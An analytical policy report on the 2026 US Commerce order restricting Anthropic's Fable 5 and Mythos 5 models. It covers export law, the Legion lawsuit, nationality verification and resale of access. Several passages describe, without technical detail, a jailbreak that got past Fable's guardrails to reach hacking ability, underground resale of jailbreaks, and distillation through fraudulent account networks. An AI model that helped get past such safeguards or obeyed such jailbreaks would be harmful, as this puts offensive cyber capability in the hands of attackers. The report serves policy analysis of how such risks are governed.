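On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

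Anthropic was more specific about its side of the settlement. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards to test both before a broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear how much of this resulted from the order, because Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and describes the promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals.

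None of the promises involves checking users' nationality, and two reports that Anthropic began to do so are almost certainly wrong. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the return of Fable 5 to a "nationality-verification regime". Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, wrote while the models were still off that Fable 5 had already come back with nationality checks. Anthropic announced a worldwide return with a new classifier, and once Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement, the company had no legal reason to sort users by nationality. Tech Jack Solutions had published the same story and corrected it in *Fable 5 identity nationality controls unconfirmed* (2026) after failing to substantiate it. The rumour may have started with a new clause in Anthropic's privacy policy, which, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New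 ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*, allowed the company to ask for a government ID "in certain circumstances".

### Sacks's account of the danger, and Anthropic's

Sacks said a partner both sides trusted had broken the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's full hacking ability. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious by any definition. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

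Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later published a retest in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The eight it names include Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

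The retest is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers nothing new, since anyone could already download a model that produced the same exploit. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because an easy flaw can show that a safeguard failed but not how much the model could do without it. The retest leaves open the important question of whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. Anthropic, which ran the retest itself and had a great deal at stake, says the technique did not expose the ability to find such flaws, but it does not describe a test on harder targets.

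How much the retest matters also depends on what the government meant to control. Hoefer distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Under the first approach, the retest greatly weakens the case for restricting Fable 5. Under the second, the retest is almost irrelevant, but by the same standard Commerce should also have restricted GPT-5.5 and several other models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to do so.

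Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler and Anthropic could both be right, because even an extraordinarily strong safeguard may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But the government had published no standard linking CAISI's findings to particular restrictions, so outsiders could not tell which findings would lead to one.

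The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had looser safeguards and did not need to get round Fable's. Concern about Chinese access might explain it. Semafor reported, citing one unnamed person, that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It later reported that officials were concerned about partners with close links to China, apparently meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. If officials did suspect such access, that would also help to explain why Lutnick relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

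Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. His denial fits the quick settlement fairly well, but not the decision to restrict only one developer.

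### Export controls and the "is informed" letter

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and are the main US controls on items with both civilian and military uses. An exporter ordinarily looks up the item on a public control list, then checks whether the destination, recipient or intended use requires a licence.

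"Technology" in these rules means information, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing method. Information can change hands without crossing a border, so the regulations also cover deemed exports. Sharing controlled technology or source code within the United States can count as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If the Indian tester moved to New York on a work visa, showing controlled source code to her there would count as exporting it to India.

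An "is informed" letter binds a single company and takes effect immediately, with no draft for the public to comment on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it issued a broader public rule. A private letter suits that purpose because the seller knows its customer and can hold back the shipment before the customer finds another supplier. Anthropic could not do the equivalent with users it could not tell apart.

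Kessler told the committee that BIS can send an "is informed" letter without formal approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, although all three review applications for export licences. An application to sell one batch of chips may therefore get more scrutiny within the government than an order that withdraws a product from customers worldwide.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about this risk, but calls it unprecedented to use the provision to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever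 their country or purpose. The government could reply that a hostile intelligence service might work through a Canadian's account, but it could equally work through an American's, which the order did not restrict.

The other provision, section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, permits interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they understood the section to require and, if not, what authority allowed it to skip that process. The word "interim" gives some support for acting before the process is complete, since an emergency measure would be of little use if it had to wait months for public comment. It gives less support for an order that names one company's models and sets no standard that other developers could apply to their own.

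### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, and any use of it. Export law fits the weights best, but the June order also covered ordinary use.

| What the government controls | Whom a licence requirement affects | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights |
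| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for certain kinds of help | Lutnick's letter named two models, not a class of answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service outside its rules |

A court might first ask whether a model is "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and Lutnick did not say which other items Fable and Mythos were needed for.

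Even if a model qualifies, it is doubtful that using it is an export. When the tester in London sends a prompt, the weights stay on a server, typically in the United States, and only text comes back to her. Reddie writes that she gains access to a capability across the border without possessing the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS consistently took the view that remote use of cloud software exports nothing unless the user receives technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. If BIS has changed its mind, any firm that sells a cloud-based vulnerability scanner to foreigners could face similar restrictions.

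If the tester works in New York, nothing crosses a border, so the government must rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if she receives a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating her use of Fable as a release is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers, but not its weights, architecture or source code.

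The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. A New York employer can therefore give a foreign colleague a compiled program, even if showing her the source code would require a licence. A user of a hosted model receives even less, because she never gets a copy of the program in any form.

Commerce could reply that selling access gives away part of the technology if a rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that the exclusion applies to object code even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. That comparison is helpful but imperfect, because an adversary that wants a model's hacking ability may be satisfied with a distilled copy whose internals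 look nothing like the original's. A stronger answer is that distillation takes a huge number of prompts. The risk might justify a licence for customers who send prompts in bulk, but somebody who asks Fable about one flaw has not copied the model.

Rozenshtein's argument about answers avoids the problem of release, because users plainly receive the answers. The regulations already control some software and equipment for cyberattacks, so a model's answer may be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop such a tool. An American engineer who emailed the same information to a contact abroad might need a licence, and it is hard to see why Anthropic should be exempt merely because a model wrote it.

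But a control on answers would be much narrower than the June order. Most of what Fable writes has nothing to do with cyberattacks, and after the changes to the Wassenaar rules, the exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response should cover much of the rest. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick identified no controlled items that the answers would help to develop, and that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers. The legal argument then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

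A control on the weights would be legally safer, but it would not affect ordinary customers. It would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign researchers, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

Commerce had the weaker case on ordinary use, mostly because its own opinions and rules supported the opposite view. It might still have won, because American judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

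### Other legal routes

Commerce could instead have put the models on its public control list. A Biden administration rule had added an entry for model weights in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

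The rule's legal status is unclear. Harvard Law Review treats it as already rescinded, but according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Reddie likewise describes the entry for weights, 4E091, as one BIS does not currently enforce. Reviving the entry would have been awkward for an administration that had condemned the rule, and it would not have stopped foreigners from sending prompts.

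Mayer Brown suggests another entry, 0Y521, a holding category that BIS could use once it had identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then check its models against the published description. This would answer the complaint about private rules for a single company, but it would not settle whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

Sanctions law covers services more easily. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the President power over many kinds of transactions with foreigners, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud-based services. However, the Act exempts "informational materials", which include books, films and, arguably, a model's answers. A judge would have to decide whether a working exploit counts as informational material or as a tool. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed"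 letter. An earlier emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, would fit even less well, because it deals with foreign products entering the United States.

Congress could settle the matter by giving BIS explicit power over remote access. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House passed such a bill on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS extend existing export controls to remote access to an item if its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, including a cloud service. The bill's supporters mostly talk about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, but this wording could also cover a hosted model if the model is a controlled item.

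The Senate version, which Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced in December 2025, is much narrower. Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* summarises it as covering cloud infrastructure that "foreign persons of concern" use from outside the United States. Cloud infrastructure means rented computing power, so a service that answers prompts probably falls outside the definition. Persons of concern are governments, organisations and people from listed countries such as China. Even if the Senate bill had been law in June, it would not have authorised a ban on Canadians, or on any foreigner working in New York. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief about access to chips, describes the Senate's definition of infrastructure as too narrow.

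Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power that BIS already had. The inference is reasonable, but legislators also pass laws to remove doubt, and judges tend to be wary of drawing conclusions from a bill that has not passed. The Office of Senator McCormick, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), claims only that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" remote access.

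After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still pending on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Freshfields, another law firm, thought it had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. Its progress since June is unclear.

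### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to the Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The San Jose start-up makes software that drafts motions and other court documents, and some of its development team are Canadians working from Canada. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and described the harm from losing it as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the judge to cancel the order and did not sue Anthropic.

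According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute, and that Fable's outputs were informational materials. Legion had good reason to focus on the limits of the government's powers. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual grounds for challenging a federal agency, so a complaint that Lutnick had merely weighed the evidence badly would have had little chance.

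The court never ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again. Shutzer, one of the firm's lawyers on the case, said it had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". American courts will sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and would again end before a court could rule, but the claimant has to keep pursuing the case.

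Anthropic had more at stake than Legion, but it chose to negotiate. It had recently filed to go public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the listing. Other developers probably have similar reasons to settle.

The order can therefore influence developers even if it was unlawful. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government had the authority to make the next developer come forward under the voluntary executive order. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" against developers that ignored the executive order, and that the industry now knew this. A developer that challenged his authority in court would earn nothing from its newest model during the case.

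## Checking identity and nationality

A provider that has to keep foreigners from using a model, but wants to keep serving everyone else, needs to know which users are foreign. Anthropic could not tell in June 2026, and the details online services normally collect would not have helped. A payment card shows which bank issued it and usually comes with a billing address. A network address gives a rough location, which is wrong whenever a company routes its staff's connections through another country. The Indian security tester in London pays with a British card and connects from a British address, just as a British colleague does, and an American student in Paris with a French bank account would appear to be French.

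### From a document to a legal status

A provider usually hires a specialist company to check identity remotely. The user photographs an identity document, and software checks whether it is genuine. The user then takes a selfie or a short video. The software compares this with the photograph on the document and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. The provider then knows who the user is, with some margin of error, but may still not know whether the user counts as foreign.

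Most American driving licences prove a name and a date of birth but not citizenship, because states issue them to foreigners too. A passport shows citizenship, and modern ones also have a chip with the issuing government's digital signature. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) puts documents with such chips in the highest of five security tiers. It excludes documents in the lowest two tiers from its certification tests because software cannot reliably detect fakes of them through a phone. A birth certificate, which has no photograph, probably belongs in one of those two tiers, yet it is the main proof of citizenship for the many Americans who have no passport.

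A home country's passport also doesn't show whether its holder has US permanent residence, refugee status or asylum, which BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists as exemptions from the US deemed-export rule. The table shows what a check of passports alone would miss.

| Invented user | Passport she shows | How US export rules treat her |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Chinese | Not a foreign person |
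| Refugee whom the United States has admitted | Perhaps none | Not a foreign person |
| Citizen of both France and the United States | French | Not a foreign person |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain | Indian | Foreign, and counts as British |
| Iranian by birth who later became Canadian | Canadian | Foreign, and counts as Canadian |

A provider that rejected foreign passports would wrongly turn away the first three. To avoid this, it must also accept green cards and asylum papers and employ reviewers who can recognise them.

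The last two cases matter if a rule bars only certain countries. BIS generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the security tester would count as British even in New York if she had permanent residence in Britain. BIS confirms this in its answer to an almost identical question. In uncertain cases, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the agency considers which country the person has stronger ties to. The arms regulations are stricter. They count every country of which a person is or has been a citizen, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers, so the Canadian in the table still counts as Iranian.

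A passport doesn't show when the holder became a citizen or whether they hold other passports. To apply the BIS rule, a provider has to ask the user, then either trust the answer or demand more papers. It must also ask again later, because people naturalise, gain permanent residence, or lose it by moving away, often years before their passport expires. Users have little reason to report a change that doesn't help them, so every clearance needs an expiry date.

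Even the US government makes mistakes about who its citizens are. Its SAVE system combines records from several agencies, and when it flags somebody who claims to be a citizen, staff check by hand. The Washington Times (2026) reports that these checks were right 98% of the time in 2025, down from 99% the year before, and that the government has cut its target to 97%. The errors usually affect people born abroad as citizens and immigrants' children who became citizens automatically through a parent. FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* reports that recently naturalised citizens also seem particularly at risk. In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 voters, and the counties that compared their lists with state records found that more than 5% of those flagged were citizens.

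An AI company would have less information for these checks, because SAVE serves government agencies. Employers can use a related system, E-Verify, which wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 people. But E-Verify checks whether people have the right to work, which many foreigners do, and it covers new employees, not customers.

### How often the checks fail

Standards bodies tolerate high error rates in identity checks. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written by the US standards agency NIST mainly for federal online services, lets automated systems accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. The limits for comparing faces are tighter, at 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 false rejection in 100. A system that barely met the document and face limits would refuse about 11% of honest applicants. Systems must also stop more than 93% of attempts to fake a live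 person. The FIDO Alliance uses the same 10% limits for documents, although its drafters call the numbers examples that need further discussion.

Many commercial products do worse than this. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,991 people in the United States, who used their own phones. The best product wrongly refused 10.5% of them, three others refused between 14% and 16%, and the worst refused 53.1%. The products have probably improved since the study, which dates from 2023 and 2024. Participants also never learned whether they had passed, whereas a real applicant who fails because of a blurred photograph can take another. The study did not measure how often the products would have admitted an impostor.

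The Department of Homeland Security tested for both kinds of error in 2025, and document checks had the worst results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven systems met the minimum standards for both security and convenience. One system rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. The department used identity documents from Maryland and California, so the results are weak evidence about passports. A system that reads a passport's signed chip should do much better.

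Software is better at comparing faces. Ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But the typical system's false matches rose elevenfold when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner, and only seven systems handled such impostors acceptably. This matters because NIST lists relatives and close associates among those who exploit other people's identities. Results for detecting a live person fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one of the 12 systems that require no action from the user met the standard for blocking fakes, as did three of the six that require some action.

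An applicant with a forged document can use their own face, so the provider relies on the document check to catch them. Someone else's genuine document passes that check, and the provider then relies on comparing faces. A single accuracy figure for a product is therefore a poor measure of how well it would keep out a determined applicant.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 1,000 of them are ineligible. A check that accepts 5% of the ineligible applicants and refuses 3% of the eligible ones wrongly admits 50 people and wrongly refuses 2,970. About three-quarters of all refusals are mistakes because eligible applicants far outnumber ineligible ones. Most of the requests a classifier blocks are benign for the same reason.

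Human reviewers could then look at every refusal. The second row of the table shows the results if they reverse 90% of the mistaken refusals and 10% of the correct ones. The third row shows the results with no reviewers and a bar on all foreigners, who make up 60,000 of the applicants.

| Invented example | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ineligible, automated check | 50 | 2,970 |
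| 1,000 ineligible, automated check and human review | 145 | 297 |
| 60,000 ineligible, automated check | 3,000 | 1,200 |

Human review reverses nine in ten of the software's wrongful refusals but almost triples the number of people wrongly admitted, which is easier to accept for ordinary security work than for dangerous biology. The third row shows a drawback of broad rules, which is that when a rule excludes more people, more of them get past the same check.

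The figure of 3,000 is probably too high, because most foreigners would show their own passports and the check would correctly refuse them. A 5% acceptance rate is a fair assumption only for people who try to deceive the check. But they can apply more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who applies five times has a 23% chance of getting in, so the provider needs to recognise and limit repeated applications.

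The cost is modest. At Wybitul's figure of less than $2 per check, 100,000 automated checks would cost under $200,000. If each of the 3,920 refusals in the first row took 20 minutes to review, the total would be about 1,300 hours, or most of a year's work for one person. NIST requires the services it covers to give applicants a way to resolve failed checks, and recommends trained "trusted referees" for people without the usual documents. AI companies could voluntarily adopt both practices for little compared with what they spend on running the models.

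### Business accounts, cloud companies and agents

The person who signs a company's contract with a provider is rarely the one who uses the model. One account may serve 20,000 employees, or a product whose users have no dealings with the provider. Legion, the start-up that sued over the June order, had both problems because it had developers in Canada and customers of its own. HSF Kramer notes a similar difficulty for multinational teams, whose members in the United States may have a tool they are not allowed to share with foreign colleagues.

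International standards already require banks to look into a client's owners and purposes, as El Harras and Salahddine (2025) explain in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*. A model provider can do the same, and that may be enough for a rule based on ownership. But these checks don't reveal the nationality of the client's staff, so the provider has to rely on the client for that information.

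The employer is better placed to check nationality because it has met its staff, though it may never have seen their passports. US law lets workers choose which valid documents to show to prove their identity and right to work. When it announced a settlement with General Motors, the Department of Justice stressed that export controls do not change this. An employer that needs to know which workers are foreign persons therefore has to run a separate check carefully.

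A provider can delegate these checks by contract, but it may not be able to pass on the liability. The letter of 12 June bound Anthropic, not its customers. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (Kurz, 2026) describes the same division in banking, where an institution may let a third party carry out some checks but remains responsible for them. A cautious provider would require the customer to check its staff, give each cleared person a separate login and keep the records.

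The provider can then audit whether every login matches a clearance record and whether connections come from the expected places. It can also inspect a sample of the records, but this would give it copies of the customer's staff passports. An independent auditor could inspect them instead and report only whether they were in order. No audit can establish who was using a login at a given time or who read the answer later.

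Identity and nationality are even harder to check when people use a model through another company's product. That company could attach a code to each request that identifies a verified user without revealing their name. If it can't or won't, the model provider can keep the restricted capability out of such products, which is largely what OpenAI and Anthropic do in their security programmes.

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company, which holds the contract and billing details, while the developer may see little more than the requests. It makes sense for the cloud company to check these customers, but if an order names the developer, the developer faces the penalties. The two companies therefore need to agree in advance on what evidence the cloud company collects and how quickly it can end a customer's access. Alternatively, the developer can register cloud customers itself, which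 is slower but produces a single list of who has access.

An AI agent has no nationality. Kurz proposes requiring every machine to be tied to a person or organisation that can be held legally responsible for it. That would establish who is accountable for the agent's requests, but not who receives the results. Suppose an American engineer at the bank starts an agent that looks for flaws, and it posts its findings in a channel that an Indian colleague reads. If the rule covers only use of the model, the bank has probably complied. If it covers controlled information, the bank may have made an export even though no foreign national logged in. The provider can record who started the agent, but only the customer can control where the findings go.

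### The developer's own staff

An AI developer's employees can access things that no customer can, including unreleased models and model weights. Just Security points out that internal models are typically more capable and less constrained than public ones. Testing whether such a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks could release controlled information to whoever runs the test, even if the model itself is not under export control.

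Defence contractors and chipmakers have managed this kind of risk for decades with technology control plans, written procedures that set out who may have access to controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

Information security needs the most adaptation. A manufacturer can log who opened which drawing, but a model can produce controlled information that was in no file until somebody asked for it. Just Security therefore recommends that developers log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' answers. Such logs deter misuse and help the company report violations. They would also contain some of the models' most dangerous answers, so the company would have to guard the logs about as closely as the models themselves.

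Just Security suggests vetting employees according to the damage they could do:

| Employees | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Legal status and a search of restricted-party lists |
| Those who query unreleased models or run tests for dangerous capabilities | A review of contacts with restricted countries |
| The few who could move weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire on matters such as foreign influence and finances, followed by continuous vetting |

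Unlike the June order, this system would require only the basic check for a Chinese engineer who works on the company's billing software and the strictest check for an American who can copy the weights.

Some foreign employees would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person, who has to stay away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Existing exceptions help nationals of partner countries, but none as broad covers Chinese nationals, and US policy under the arms regulations is to refuse them licences. Just Security expects that developers would have to keep Chinese employees out of certain weapons-related tests but could otherwise let them use the models. This would burden those employees, but far less than losing access to the models altogether.

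A company can't search intelligence files, so the strictest vetting depends on government help. About a week before the order against Anthropic, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which he told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Just Security, the forms of help listed in the memorandum include "assisting with personnel vetting".

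Such help could also ease a conflict with the law of California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. It also suggests that Congress could override the Californian procedures for a few defined roles.

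Either change would protect intelligence sources, but if the government advised against an employee, that employee could not see the reason or correct it. Many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers collapsed on investigation, so mistakes seem likely enough to justify an independent reviewer with clearance to read the file.

### Privacy and equal treatment

Checking every user means collecting passports and face images from an enormous number of people, nearly all of them harmless. Anyone who stole this data could use it for years, because people can't replace their faces as they can a stolen passport.

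The provider can reduce the danger by deleting the documents quickly. In the study by Fatima and colleagues, the identity companies had to erase participants' data within 24 hours. A provider could keep only the result of the check, its date and its expiry date. But then it would have little evidence to show an official who suspected it had never checked properly, and after the threat of criminal penalties in June, its lawyers would probably want to keep more.

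European data-protection law also restricts these checks. A company may process personal data to meet a legal duty, but the duty has to come from EU or member-state law, so an order from the US Commerce Department does not qualify. The provider could argue instead that its legitimate interest in obeying the order outweighs the user's interests. To identify users with facial-recognition software, it would generally need their explicit consent, which may not count as freely given if a user who refuses loses a tool she needs at work. Kurz notes that collecting the strongest evidence from everyone at the outset also conflicts with the duty to collect no more data than necessary.

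Discrimination law treats staff and customers differently. For staff, the Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) warns that employers generally may not hire or fire based on citizenship, immigration status or national origin, and reports that some have broken the law because they misunderstood export controls. According to the National Law Review, the department advises employers not to restrict a job to US citizens just because it involves controlled items. An AI developer that hired only Americans to comply with the June order would therefore have risked breaking federal discrimination law.

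The legality of excluding customers by nationality depends largely on whether a government requires it. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. A Californian provider that barred foreigners under a valid federal order would therefore have a defence that it would lack if it acted on its own initiative. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and covers services as well as jobs, and a US government order would not obviously be a defence in a British court.

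A neutrally worded rule can also have unequal effects if the software makes more mistakes with some groups. One of the five products in the study by Fatima and colleagues refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than others. Two performed equally well across all groups, within the margin of error, so the problem is avoidable. NIST requires a face-matching system's error rate for any demographic group to be no more than 25% higher than for the whole population. A provider that buys identity checks could write the same limit into the contract.

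### Proving only what the rule requires

Providers would have less data to protect if they stopped collecting whole documents when they need only one fact. In July 2026, Kurz proposed an identity record that users could carry between services, disclosing more only when something they want to do requires it. For example, someone might join with just a contact address and prove her status later if she asked for a restricted capability.

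The record keeps two things apart that a simple "verified" label runs together: which facts a user has disclosed, and who stands behind each of them. A user's own word is weak support for a fact, while confirmation by a public authority is strong. In Kurz's notation, an act *a* makes the demand

D(a) = {(r, s_min(a, r)) : r ∈ R(a)}

where R(a) is the set of facts the act requires and s_min is the minimum strength of support for each. For a rule like the June order, R(a) might contain a single fact, that the user is not a foreign person, with a public authority or a trusted checker behind it. The provider would not learn her birthplace, her other citizenships or whether she is a refugee.

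The required strength should rise with the opportunity for deception, δ, and the weight of the consequences, κ, which Kurz writes as A ≈ f(δ·κ). This formula can't be used to calculate the required strength, because f and the units are unspecified. Because it multiplies δ and κ, an act with a thousandth of the opportunity for deception and a thousand times the consequences would require the same proof as an ordinary one, but many people would want stricter checks if the consequence were an epidemic.

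Kurz also attaches dates to a person's ties to each country, so the record can reflect a move or naturalisation. Each time a service relies on the record, it stores what the record showed, which law applied and who was liable. A provider could use this to prove that it had checked properly under the rules in force at the time.

Kurz limits trust in a company to trust in the people who act for it. If two directors must sign together, the less well verified one sets the limit; if either may sign alone, the better verified one does. This is a sensible defence against shell companies, but it does little for a business account with 20,000 users, because verifying the chief executive thoroughly doesn't establish the staff's nationalities.

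Kurz compares how well the design and existing approaches meet requirements from money-laundering, identity and data-protection law. This comparison can show that the parts of the design fit together, but not how often honest people would fail the checks or impostors would pass them. Today an impostor has to deceive each provider separately. If providers reuse a shared record, one successful deception might give an impostor access to several services, and one mistaken refusal might exclude an honest person from them.

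The scheme also needs somebody to vouch for the facts. Governments hold the best evidence, and Kurz expects state schemes such as the European identity wallet to make verification faster. But he does not want to depend on them, and would also accept notaries and similar officials. That would help a scientist in a country with no digital identity scheme, if AI companies trusted her notary.

A provider can adopt the most useful part without waiting for the rest. It can ask the identity company to keep the user's documents available for auditors and report only whether the user meets the rule and when the clearance expires.

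## Resale, shared accounts and distillation

An identity check establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may use it later. Suppose a provider correctly vets 10,000 people, and 100 of them each sell their access to a different reseller, who serves 200 customers. The model then has 20,000 unvetted users. A stricter identity check would not help, because all 100 sellers are who they claim to be.

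Unapproved users can also gain access when colleagues share an account, a thief steals one, or a company hides its real owner. Distillation has a more lasting effect, because a competitor that trains its own model on the provider's answers keeps that model even after the provider closes the account.

### Resold access

A reseller opens many accounts and passes its customers' requests through them. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, so it cannot tell which country the customers are in or what they do for a living. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Its operators mixed requests from AI developers with requests from unrelated customers, which made both harder to detect.

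Rapid7 (2026), a security company, found underground services that sell criminals access to AI by subscription, with private support and a promise of reduced logging. Most of the sellers seem to resell commercial services behind a new interface, use jailbreaks, or adapt open-weight models rather than build their own.

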